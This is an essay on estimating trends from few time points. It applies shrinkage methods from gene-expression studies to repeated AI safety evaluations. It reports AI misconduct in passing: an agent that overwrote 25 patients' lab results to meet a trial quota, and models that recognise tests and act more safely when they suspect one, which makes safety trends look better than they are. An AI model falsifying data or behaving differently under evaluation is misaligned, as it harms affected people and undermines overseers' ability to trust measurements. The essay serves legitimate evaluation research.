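# Estimating trends from few time points: shrinkage across genes and across AI safety evaluations

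## The problem: many series, few time points

Researchers often want to estimate a trend from very little data, but a single series of three or six measurements gives a poor estimate. If they have measured many similar quantities at the same few times, they can use all of them to improve the estimate for each one. In the early 2000s, statisticians adapted this idea to experiments that follow thousands of genes at once. People who test AI systems for dangerous or dishonest behaviour now collect similar data, with many behaviours and few model versions. It is an open question how much the methods for genes would help them.

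The following terms apply to both fields. A *series* is one quantity followed over time, such as the activity of one gene. A *round* is one occasion of measurement. A *replicate* is a repeated measurement of the same series in the same round.

### Gene-expression time courses

A cell uses a gene by copying its DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), and the amount of that mRNA in a sample is the gene's expression level. Two technologies measure thousands of expression levels at once. A microarray is a chip covered with spots of short pieces of DNA. Each spot binds material from one gene, and a brighter spot means more mRNA. RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) reads fragments of RNA and counts how many came from each gene. A time course repeats the measurement at several times, either while an organism or tissue develops or after an event such as an infection or a drug dose.

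Tai and Speed (2006) used a typical example in *A Multivariate Empirical Bayes Statistic for Replicated Microarray Time Course Data*. Biologists infected four-week-old normal and mutant thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*) with powdery mildew to find out which genes respond differently in the two kinds of plant. They collected mRNA before infection and then 6 hours and 1, 3, 5 and 7 days after it, according to Irizarry's lecture slides, *Time Course Experiments*. They could not sample the same plant twice, so each time point used new plants. With two kinds of plant, six time points and four replicates, the experiment took 48 microarrays, each measuring 22,810 probe sets (a probe set corresponds roughly to one gene).

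The data table therefore has 22,810 rows and 48 columns, or more than a million numbers, but only 48 for each gene. After Tai and Speed subtracted each normal plant's value from its mutant partner's, each gene had 24 numbers, four at each of six times. A chip with twice as many genes would double the number of rows without adding any time points.

The slides describe a second experiment, on immature brain cells from rats that mature in a dish. Here the researchers wanted to know which genes change at all. They sampled four independent preparations of cells on days 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 13. Uneven gaps like these are common in this field because biologists sample more often when they expect faster change.

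Both experiments are well within the usual range. Tai and Speed put the number of genes at 1,000 to 40,000 and the number of time points at 5 to 10 for shorter courses and 11 to 20 for longer ones. Experimenters who replicate typically have two to five replicates, but many do not replicate, mainly because of cost.

RNA-seq has not changed these dimensions much. A Rutgers summary of a 2021 paper by Tian, Cheng and Wei still gives three to 20 time points and few or no replicates. The methods review *Temporal Dynamic Methods for Bulk RNA-Seq Time Series Data* lists designs with four to nine time points and two to five replicates, and *FunPat*, a paper on one such method, gives three replicates as the usual maximum. Sequencing is cheaper than it was, but its price still determines the design, according to the review *Dynamics in Transcriptomics*. The simulations in *grandR*, a paper on a software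 package, start from a total of 6 to 12 samples per condition. That total includes replicates, so six samples allow three time points measured twice or six measured once.

### Why standard time-series methods do not fit

Tai and Speed name three standard time-series methods that they cannot use on series this short: Fourier analysis, ARMA models and wavelets. All three find regularities within one long series. Fourier analysis splits a series into cycles of different lengths, and it can distinguish a cycle from noise only if the cycle repeats several times. An ARMA (autoregressive moving-average) model predicts each value from the values and errors just before it, but a series of six time points contains only five consecutive pairs for estimating that relationship. Wavelets split a series into brief fluctuations at different scales, and six points allow very few scales. The standard forms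 of these methods also assume equal gaps between measurements.

When a process happens only once in the experiment, as an infection does, analysts have few expectations about the shape of a gene's response, so they cannot make up for the missing time points by assuming a curve. They know what shape to look for when the process repeats, as the daily rhythm and cell division do.

To judge whether a gene has really changed, the analyst must know how much its measurements vary by chance and how the errors at different times are correlated. This takes 21 numbers per gene for six time points (six variances and fifteen covariances) and 36 for eight. Four replicates are too few to estimate them all. For one gene in the brain-cell experiment, Irizarry shows an estimated 8 × 8 table of variances and covariances that has no variation in five of its eight independent directions. This is an artefact,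 because four replicates can reveal variation in at most three directions, whatever the gene is doing.

### Safety evaluations repeated over model versions

A large language model is a program, trained on text, that writes answers and can also operate software as an "agent". A safety evaluation puts a model through a fixed set of situations and records how often it does something it should not, such as deceiving a user. Developers often replace their models, and when evaluators repeat the evaluation on the next version, they have two time points and can estimate a rough trend.

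One of the smaller datasets comes from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. In one of its 40 scenarios, the agent must recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial, but the database holds only 30. One model overwrote the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients to fill the quota. Each scenario has two wordings, so each model gets about 80 runs, and a panel of other models judges whether it misbehaved. Li and colleagues tested an older and a newer version from each of nine model families. Laid out like the gene data, their results form a table with a row for each family and a column for each version, where each cell is the percentage of about 80 runs in which the model misbehaved. For instance, the rate rose from 6.3% to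 21.2% in the GPT family and fell from 55.6% to 43.8% in the Gemini Pro family.

The AI developer Anthropic tests models on a larger scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document of test results released with the model, describes about 4,100 test sessions for each model, based on about 2,100 scenarios. In each session, one AI model probes the model under test and another scores its conduct on several dozen dimensions, including flattery, false claims to have finished a task, and attempts to get around a required approval. The card compares Mythos 5.1 with only a few earlier models.

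New rounds arrive at uneven intervals here too. The Mythos 5.1 card is dated 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, followed three weeks later. The release described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came seven weeks after that.

One behaviour measured across these releases is a good example of a short series. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects four figures from Anthropic for how often a model appears to treat a test as a test and to let that affect its behaviour. A judge model infers this from readings of the tested model's internal activity. The share of transcripts was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The figures rise steadily in release order, but Opus and Mythos are separate classes of model, so they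 might be better read as two series of two points each, from 32% to 36% for Opus and from 35% to 43% for Mythos. Either way, there are few points to fit a trend to.

Independent researchers usually have no more rounds than this. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, describes earlier work that compared two versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three versions on each of nine platforms, and four versions in each of three model families. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases from four families, which gives two rounds per family. Attacks designed to draw out harmful answers succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models.

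Developers can get extra rounds by testing checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Anthropic tracked how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in its reasoning during reinforcement learning, and plotted six points, each covering one sixth of that phase. The thale cress experiment also had six rounds. Outside evaluators seldom have access to a closed model's checkpoints.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) writes a sequence of checkpoints as M₀, M₁, …, M_T and a measured behaviour as B(M_t), so each behaviour has one number per checkpoint. In the paper's invented example, a medical chatbot correctly tells users to seek urgent help in 85%, then 90%, then 20% of emergencies. The paper counts a change as a behavioural shift if it exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, here 10 percentage points. A 70-point fall is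 clear without much statistics, but most published changes are much closer to the size of the noise.

### The two tables side by side

The parts of a gene study correspond to those of a repeated evaluation as follows. The gene dimensions come from Tai and Speed, and the evaluation dimensions from the studies just described.

| | Gene-expression time course | Repeated safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
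| Series | Expression of one gene | One behaviour in one model family |
| Round | Time point, such as 6 hours after infection | Model version or training checkpoint |
| Independent unit | Organism, or preparation of cells | Training run |
| Repeated measurement of one unit | Repeated assay of the same sample | Repeated run of the same trained model |
| Number of series | 1,000 to 40,000 | Nine to several dozen |
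| Number of rounds | 5 to 20 | Usually 2 to 4 |
| Replicates per round | 2 to 5, often none | About 80 to about 4,100 runs |

The last two rows show the first important difference. Gene studies are usually short of both rounds and replicates, because each extra sample costs money and often requires another organism. Evaluations are mainly short of rounds. An evaluator can rerun the test on today's model to get a more precise figure, but can't add a round until there is a new version to test.

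More runs do reduce sampling error. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so even two tests of an unchanged model rarely agree exactly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an early comparison of GPT versions in which repeating a question to the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The *standard error* is the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate. If a model misbehaves in 30% of runs, and the runs are independent, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 80 runs and about 0.7 points with 4,100.

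Those figures are somewhat optimistic, since runs that share a scenario tend to give similar results. Kaplan asks a model 30 questions in six wordings each, for 180 prompts, but counts only the 30 questions as independent. More runs of one trained model also can't show how results vary across trained models, because 4,100 sessions with that model are more like 4,100 assays of a single plant than a sample of many plants.

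### Borrowing strength

Restaurant reviews show how other series can help. Suppose a new restaurant has three reviews, all five stars, while most restaurants in the town average between 3.5 and 4.5. Few people would expect the new restaurant to still have a perfect score after a thousand reviews. An average of three reviews has a large standard error, so it could easily be half a star away from the restaurant's long-run average.

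A *prior* is what someone would believe about the restaurant before reading its reviews. In this town, a sensible prior would centre on about four stars, with averages above 4.5 unlikely. A cautious diner would combine the prior with the three reviews and guess, say, 4.3. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. It moves a noisy estimate towards a reference value, and the noisier the estimate, the further it moves. An average of 4.8 from 2,000 reviews would hardly move, because averaging that many reviews leaves little noise.

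The diner used the other restaurants to form a prior and improve the guess about this one, which is called *borrowing strength*. In *empirical Bayes*, a statistician estimates the prior from a whole collection of data and then applies it to each member of that collection.

The diner's reasoning assumes there is no reason to treat the new restaurant as different from the rest, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. If the chef had already run a celebrated restaurant elsewhere, the town's average would be the wrong reference value. Even when the assumption is reasonable, shrinkage can make an individual guess worse. If the new restaurant really is the best in town, for example, 4.3 is further from the truth than the raw score of five. But a good prior reduces the average error across all the restaurants.

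For repeated evaluations, the quantity to shrink would be the change from one version to the next. The GPT family's rise of almost 15 points is estimated from about 80 runs of each version. The other eight families provide some information about how large such changes usually are, and an analyst who looks only at GPT ignores it.

Other series can also help estimate the noise in each one. With three or four replicates, some genes will show almost identical values by chance, so a trivial change in such a gene looks highly reliable. Tai and Speed correct for this by pulling each gene's estimated variances and covariances towards values common to all the genes, a step they call moderation. Irizarry justifies it the same way, noting that short time courses give poor estimates of these variances and that, in simulations, borrowing strength across genes improves the search for genes that change.

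### A proposal for safety trends

Applying these methods to trends in AI safety is not yet standard practice and still needs testing. Kaplan's survey of statistical work on language-model evaluation covers error bars, comparisons of two models on the same questions, and corrections for an unreliable AI judge. It mentions no method that uses one behaviour or model family to improve the estimate for another. One survey cannot prove that nobody has tried this, but Li and colleagues also calculate a separate interval for each of their nine families, and Anthropic plots each score with its own error bar. In the work that *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* describes, Cannavale and colleagues come closest, with a regression across versions that allows for repeated measurements. A regression of that type estimates an average trend and does not adjust the estimate for any individual family.

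Shrinkage will probably transfer imperfectly from genes to AI evaluations. A gene study can estimate its prior from thousands of series, while an evaluation may have only nine. Model families also differ in ways known beforehand, such as who trained them and for what purpose, which makes it harder to treat them as exchangeable. The consequences of error differ too. A biologist who misses one responsive gene among hundreds usually still has a useful list, but an evaluator may be looking for the one model that has become dangerous, and shrinkage would pull that model's result towards the rest.

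## Define the change and decide what counts as a replicate

To better estimate the GPT family's rise in rule-breaking, from 6.3% to 21.2%, an analyst must first decide which change to estimate. It could be the change in how two particular models behave in the test's 40 scenarios, in how they behave in situations of that general kind, or in what sort of model the developer's training tends to produce. This choice affects both the standard error and the kind of repetition that would reduce it.

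### Three possible targets

An *item* is one question or scenario in a test. The narrowest target is the *fixed-set score*, the rate at which a trained model would misbehave on the test's own items if an evaluator ran it on them indefinitely. The *population rate* is the model's rate of misbehavior across all the similar situations that could have been items. The *training tendency* is the average population rate of all the models that one training method could produce. One method can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the training examples are random. A number called the *seed* fixes these choices, so changing the seed gives a somewhat different model.

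Trained model j misbehaves on item i with probability p_ij. The model's fixed-set score is the average of p_ij over the N items in the test. Its population rate, μ_j, is the average over every item that might have been in the test. The training tendency, μ, is the average of μ_j over all possible training runs. The change is the newer version's value minus the older version's, for whichever of these three targets the analyst has chosen.

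*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the fixed-set score (*benchmark accuracy*) from the population rate (*generalized accuracy*). Keller and colleagues tested 22 large language models on three sets of questions and calculated intervals in several ways. The simple-average method treats each question's score as one observation and divides the standard deviation by √n. A "regression-free" method uses several trials of each question. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) is a regression that treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw.

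NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows the results for one set of difficult science questions. All the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy, but their intervals differed. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than the regression-free method, and wider than necessary. For generalized accuracy, the simple average's intervals were valid but again the widest, while the GLMM's were the narrowest but required more assumptions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also account for the choice of questions. As a result, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

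Safety evaluators usually want the population rate, since users won't meet the test's exact scenarios. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the fixed set as a target only when the items themselves matter, as in a driving test with published questions. A list of requests that a model must always refuse would be a similar case. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model needs that model's own rate, however much luck went into its training. The training tendency is the relevant quantity for claiming that a company's models are becoming less honest, or for predicting how honest the next one will be.

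The analyst must also choose a scale. In percentage points, the GPT family's rise (14.9) and the Gemini Pro family's fall (11.8) are similar in size. On the log-odds scale, where a rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), the rise is 1.39 and the fall is 0.47, because gaining 15 points from 6% means more than tripling the rate. Percentage points are closer to the number of extra bad episodes users would encounter, while log-odds better show how much a rare behaviour has multiplied.

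### Runs, items and trained models

Suppose a test has 40 scenarios, and a model misbehaves in 10% of runs on half of them and 50% of runs on the other half, for an overall rate of 30%. The outcome of a single run on a randomly chosen scenario has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Of this, 0.04 comes from differences between scenarios, which Wang calls data variance, and 0.17 comes from chance within a scenario, which Wang calls prediction variance.

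With one run per scenario, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points for the fixed-set score, √(0.17/40), and 7.2 points for the population rate, √(0.21/40). If the evaluator runs every scenario 100 times, the error in the fixed-set score drops to 0.7 points. The error in the population rate drops only to 3.2 points, and more runs would hardly lower it, because the test still has only 40 scenarios. If the evaluator instead used the same 4,000 runs to test 4,000 different scenarios once each, the error in the population rate would be 0.7 points.

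Training runs add another level. If an evaluator tests J models from the same training method on the same N items, with R runs of each item, the variance of the estimated training tendency is

σ²_train/J + σ²_item/N + σ²_both/(JN) + σ²_run/(JNR).

Here σ²_train is the variance between training runs, σ²_item is the variance between items, and σ²_run is the chance variation within an item. σ²_both is the variance that arises because different items are hard for different models.

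| What the evaluator adds | What averages out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same items | Chance variation within an item | Differences between items and between training runs |
| New items | Chance variation and differences between items | Differences between training runs |
| Training runs, tested on the same items | Chance variation and differences between training runs | Differences between items |

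Most evaluations test one trained model per version, so J = 1 and the variance of the estimate includes all of σ²_train, no matter how many runs and items the evaluator adds.

Item difficulty affects a single score, but it mostly subtracts out of a change between versions if both are tested on the same items. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of 164 programming problems. The standard error of the difference between them would be 6 percentage points if they had been tested on different problems. It is 4 points when both are tested on the same problems, and 1 to 2 points when the evaluator also averages many answers to each problem. Wang found that when the items are the same, chance variation in the answers usually exceeds the remaining variation between items. Repeated runs therefore help more with estimating a change than with estimating a single score.

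How much extra runs or extra problems help depends on the test. In NIST's data, the models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables and one about the validity of arguments. Their answers to the same argument problem varied more from run to run, while the table problems differed more from each other in difficulty. Extra runs would therefore make the estimate more precise for the arguments than for the tables, and the reverse is true of extra problems.

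Many safety scores also vary with the AI model that judges the answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured this variation on 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls to the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

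### Technical and biological replicates

Biologists distinguish two kinds of repetition that an evaluator might confuse. A *technical replicate* repeats the measurement on the same organism, and a *biological replicate* measures another organism. *Reduce or not reduce*, a guide to planning animal experiments, gives the example of three wells on a laboratory plate containing material from one mouse. Averaging the three wells reduces measurement error, but the sample size for a conclusion about mice is the number of mice. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* likewise warns against confusing technical replication with sample size. It advises researchers comparing biological conditions on a limited budget to spend it on biological replicates.

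Repeated runs of one AI model are technical replicates, like repeated assays of one animal. Many such measurements are enough for decisions about that model or animal, but they don't show how much others of its kind differ.

Single-cell sequencing measures gene expression in each cell separately, so a few mice can supply thousands of observations, and many researchers have mistakenly treated every cell as a replicate. In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021) collected 18 datasets in which a laboratory had measured the same kind of purified cells both individually and in bulk. They judged 14 statistical methods by how well their single-cell results matched the bulk results. The six best methods all combined the cells from each animal first and then compared the animals' totals. These methods lost their advantage when Squair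 and colleagues combined random groups of cells instead, because each group contained cells from several animals. This evened out the differences between animals and made the data look less variable than they were.

The team then simulated data with no difference between the treated and untreated groups. Methods that compared individual cells still reported hundreds of affected genes. Simulating more animals reduced the number of false discoveries, but simulating more cells per animal increased it. To see why, suppose each group has J animals with C cells each. The variance of the group's average is

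σ²_animal/J + σ²_cell/(JC),

but an analyst who treats all JC cells as independent calculates (σ²_animal + σ²_cell)/(JC). As C grows, the calculated variance approaches zero while the true variance never falls below σ²_animal/J. The interval becomes narrower, and the analyst grows more confident in what may be only a difference between a few animals.

Squair and colleagues also checked predictions in mice with spinal cord injuries. They used a different technique to measure 19 genes that one method had flagged and the other had not. They confirmed five of the six genes flagged by comparing animals, but only three of the 13 flagged by comparing cells. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions*, a separate comparison of 18 methods, also found many false positives when methods ignored biological replicates.

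Evaluators can make the same mistake with items. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because adding items narrows the interval without reducing the error from the choice of judge or prompt. Many items are also near-copies of one another. If a test contains n prompts in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the prompts carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kaplan's 180 prompts in groups of six are therefore equivalent to about 51 independent prompts if ρ is 0.5. Kaplan's more cautious count of 30 assumes that ρ is 1.

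Often nobody has labelled the groups. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, found them by computing how similar the prompts are in meaning. All 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined showed some clustering. In a closer study of four sets of adversarial prompts, they concluded that standard methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Standard errors would then be too small by a factor of about 1.1 to 2.4, the square roots of those figures.

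Their correction can also change the estimates. On one prompt set, two small models had ordinary success rates of 31% and 21%, but corrected rates of 26% and 24%. Part of this shift occurs because the two averages measure different things. The ordinary average counts every prompt equally, whereas the corrected one counts every group equally, so 20 variations on one trick no longer outweigh a trick that appears once. An evaluator should choose between these weightings before looking at the results.

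### How much training runs differ

The closest thing to a biological replicate in AI is a second training run with the same method. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the safety of such replicates in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with small language models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different data mixtures, with three seeds per mixture. They ran the same safety training separately on two copies of each model, using different seeds, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of about 3,200 harmful requests and counted how often each model failed to refuse.

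With about 64,000 answers per model, chance in the answers adds an error of at most 0.2 percentage points to a model's score on those requests. But an estimate of a data mixture's average from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three separately pretrained models reduced this to 1.99 points, as expected from dividing by √3. Across all the models, the data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance in failure rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the interval for the data mixture is 12% to 70%), but they suggest that about half of the variation between models came from chance differences in training.

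Two models trained on the same mixture would therefore typically differ by about 4.9 points (3.44 × √2). When Chang and colleagues compared two mixtures using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time. If large commercial models vary as much, a five-point change between versions is weak evidence about a developer's methods, even if the two models really do differ.

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the models again from its original seed. The set of requests the retrained model failed on resembled the original's only slightly more than that of a model trained from a new seed. But two models built on the same pretraining run failed on almost the same requests. This matters for trends because a developer may build several releases on one pretrained model. Those releases would share much of their random variation, somewhat like repeated samples from one animal,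 and outsiders often don't know which releases share a pretrained model.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, further trained two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap probably comes from randomness in the answers, since scores also varied noticeably when the team retested the same model five times. Outside safety, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports variation between training seeds of roughly twice the usual sampling error.

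All these experiments used small models because repeating a large training run is expensive. Outsiders cannot measure σ²_train for the leading developers' models, and the developers may rarely train the same large model twice.

### Batch effects that coincide with time

More replicates don't help when the measurement changes between rounds. Biologists call samples they process together a batch, and a *batch effect* is a difference that comes from the processing. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes how a research team compared gene expression in people of European and Asian descent and found thousands of differences. Akey and colleagues reanalysed the data and noticed that the team had measured most of the European samples two years before the Asian ones. The year of measurement probably caused more than 4,000 of the apparent differences.

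Time courses are especially vulnerable to batch effects. *Establishing an analytic pipeline for genome-wide DNA methylation* describes these effects as almost unavoidable when researchers collect samples over a long period, and as most misleading when the batches align with the change under study. Biologists can often avoid that alignment by storing the samples and then randomly assigning early and late ones to the same batches.

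If the batches overlap with the groups under study, analysts can also correct the data afterwards. ComBat, a method for gene data, estimates how far each batch is shifted or stretched and brings all batches to a common scale. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to AI models' judgements of whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Transcripts written by Claude models generally looked more like real use, whichever model did the judging. The team could estimate and partly remove this effect because every judge read transcripts from every source. If each round of an evaluation is its own batch, no such comparison is possible. Giving all the rounds the same average would then remove the real change along with the artefact.

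In AI evaluation, the judge is the most obvious thing that might change between rounds. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge scores both versions, except where the behaviour changes in a way the judge can't detect. If a new judge scores the second round, the difference between the judges becomes part of the apparent change. That difference could easily exceed the change in the model, since judges were the largest source of variance in Messing's safety data. This is a realistic worry, because AILuminate has replaced a panel of judge models with a single purpose-built one.

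The prompt can change too, and so can the *harness*, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. Messing treats a new harness as a new version of the prompt. A single setting can hide a change. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, a growing share of which was harmful. When the model could reason before answering, its answers looked unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share grew.

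An evaluator can copy the biologists' remedy by running the old and new models side by side with the same judge, prompts and harness. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the evaluator can at least use the new judge to score its saved answers.

### Models that recognise tests

An unaltered test can also come to measure something different, because newer models may be better at recognising it as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's. Anthropic's lowest score is from its small model, Haiku,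 so part of that increase may reflect size.

These figures show what models can do when asked, but models may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. Anthropic's rising figures for apparent recognition that affects behaviour are more direct evidence of a trend. OpenAI also reports that reasoning about such matters increased during training of o3 and newer models, and that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

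The evidence is mixed on how much suspecting a test changes a model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026) tests AI models that control simulated robots in hazardous situations. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% otherwise. Two other models showed a gap in the same direction. But the study found no systematic influence on outcomes, and the gap could have another cause, for instance if the most obvious hazards also look the most like tests. Kaplan found that the most test-like questions showed as much change as the others.

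Suppose, however, that suspicion does cause the whole gap between 39% and 24%. If the share of episodes in which the model suspects a test rises from 20% to 60%, its measured rate of unsafe behaviour falls from 36% to 30%. In real use, where it suspects nothing, it would still behave unsafely 39% of the time. A plot of the test results would therefore show a safety improvement that had not happened. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises this possibility about training that OpenAI used to reduce covert misbehaviour, since the same training made the models more aware of their situation.

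### Why pooling cannot remove a shared error

Batch effects usually affect many series at once. *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation* cites an analysis of nine large public datasets in which up to 99.5% of measured quantities correlated with some technical variable. Similarly, a stricter judge would raise the apparent rate of misbehaviour in every model family.

Write the measured change in series k as

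y_k = δ_k + b + e_k,

where δ_k is the true change, b an error that all the series share, and e_k the series' own sampling error. Averaging many series makes the e_k largely cancel, but b remains. Shrinkage has the same limitation. If it moves each estimate a fraction B of the way to the group mean ȳ, the new estimate is (1 − B)y_k + Bȳ. Both y_k and ȳ contain b, so the result contains (1 − B)b + Bb, which is b again, whatever the value of B. The spread between the series gives no warning either, since b cancels whenever one series is subtracted from another.

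Pooling can even make such an error look more like a real change. With 80 runs per version and rates near 30%, the change in one family has a standard error of about 7 points, so a judge that adds 5 points to every rate in the second round would be easy to miss. The average change over nine families has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the same 5 points would look like a statistically significant rise in misbehaviour. If the error differs between families, as it may with test recognition, pooling can reduce the part that varies but not the part the families share.

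To estimate b, an analyst needs something known not to have changed. In one of the datasets Squair and colleagues used, the experimenters added equal amounts of synthetic mRNA to every sample, so any difference in its measured level had to be an error. Rerunning an old AI model with the new judge and harness can similarly reveal errors caused by changes in the measurement. It can't reveal errors caused by newer models recognising tests better, because the old model's ability to recognise them hasn't changed.

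## Estimate each trend alone, and choose between more rounds and more runs

Once an analyst has chosen a target and kept the measurement constant between rounds, the simplest way to estimate a trend is to use its own series alone. Shrinkage starts from this estimate, and the estimate's standard error determines how far shrinkage should move it.

### What a few rounds can show

The simplest model of a trend is a straight line. For one series, write the score in round t as

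y_t = α + βt + u_t + e_t,

where α sets the level of the line and β is its slope, the change per round. The term u_t is the distance between the line and that version's true rate, and e_t is the sampling error that comes from testing the version a limited number of times. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, estimates the slope as

β̂ = Σ(t − t̄)y_t / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average time.

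With two rounds, the slope is the difference between the two scores. The line passes through both points, so we can't estimate the noise from how well it fits. With three equally spaced rounds, the slope is (y₃ − y₁)/2, so the middle round has no effect on it. A series of 20%, 30%, 40% has the same slope as 20%, 60%, 40%. The middle round only helps show how far the scores depart from a straight line, through the single number y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃, which is 0 for the first series and −60 for the second.

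A *degree of freedom* is an independent piece of information left over after a fit. Three rounds leave one after fitting a line and none after fitting a curve with one bend, which can pass through any three points. Four rounds leave two for the line and one for the curve, and each further round adds one to both. An analyst who wants to estimate curvature and check it against the noise therefore needs at least four rounds, and preferably more.

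If the analyst has to estimate the noise from the scatter around the line, a short series gives a very wide interval. A 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the slope with three rounds, 4.3 with four and 3.2 with five, compared with 1.96 if the analyst already knew the size of the noise. For example, Anthropic's four figures for test recognition that affects behaviour are 32%, 35%, 36% and 43%. Even if the Opus and Mythos models belonged in one series, the slope would be 3.4 points per release with a standard error of 0.85. The 95% interval would run from −0.3 to 7.1, so by this test the figures are compatible with no trend, even though they rise every time.

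When a version lies further from the line than sampling error can explain, the trend may have bent, or that version may just be unusual. We can't tell which from one short series, even if we know the sampling error, so information about the usual size of u_t has to come from elsewhere.

Some methods ignore the order of the rounds. Mutarelli, Cicatiello and colleagues (2008), in *Time-course analysis of genome-wide gene expression data*, point out that many gene researchers adapted tests designed for static experiments, which treat each time point as a separate group. Such tests often give the same result if the time points are shuffled. They would treat rates of 20%, 30% and 40% in successive versions the same as 30%, 20% and 40%, although the slope is 10 points per version in the first case and 5 in the second.

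Mutarelli and colleagues compared four methods on cells sampled before a dose of estrogen and at 11 times over the next 32 hours. The simplest ran a separate test at each time and kept the genes that passed at three consecutive times. Tai and Speed's method allows for correlation between times but doesn't use the lengths of the gaps between them. The other two methods fit a smooth curve to each gene. An evaluator with three model versions has too few rounds for most of these methods, but can still use the order of the versions by estimating a slope.

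### Compare versions on the same items

For two versions A and B tested on the same N items, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)]/N,

where the variances and the covariance are taken across items. If both versions tend to fail on the same items, the covariance is positive and the difference is more precise than it would be with separate sets of items. Wang's rule of thumb for many tests is that pairing makes the variance of the difference about equal to the variance of one model's score. Without pairing, it would be about twice that.

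The GPT family's rise from 6.3% to 21.2% shows how the gain from pairing depends on which items each version misbehaved on. If each version had 80 independent runs, one per item, the older one misbehaved in 5 and the newer one in 17. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 5.3 points for the difference. With pairing, only items on which the versions behaved differently count as evidence of a change. If the newer version misbehaved on the same 5 items plus 12 others, the standard error is 4.0 points. If it misbehaved on 17 different items, the standard error is 5.6 points. The totals are the same in both cases, so evaluators need to keep the results for each item to calculate the paired standard error.

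Averaging repeated answers can add to the gain from pairing. Wang describes two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested repeatedly on 500 coding problems. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between them. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

With more than two versions, the analyst can calculate a slope for each item and average them. An item's difficulty doesn't affect its slope because the terms (t − t̄) add up to zero. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) develops a more general statistical model, with an average for each AI model and a random effect for each question. For two AI models it gives the ordinary paired test, and it also handles larger sets of models, related questions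 and missing results. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six AI models and 1,497 questions, and concluded that claims about model rankings need to account for both the pairing and the number of comparisons. Five versions allow ten pairwise comparisons but have only one overall slope, which is a good reason to choose the slope as the main result in advance.

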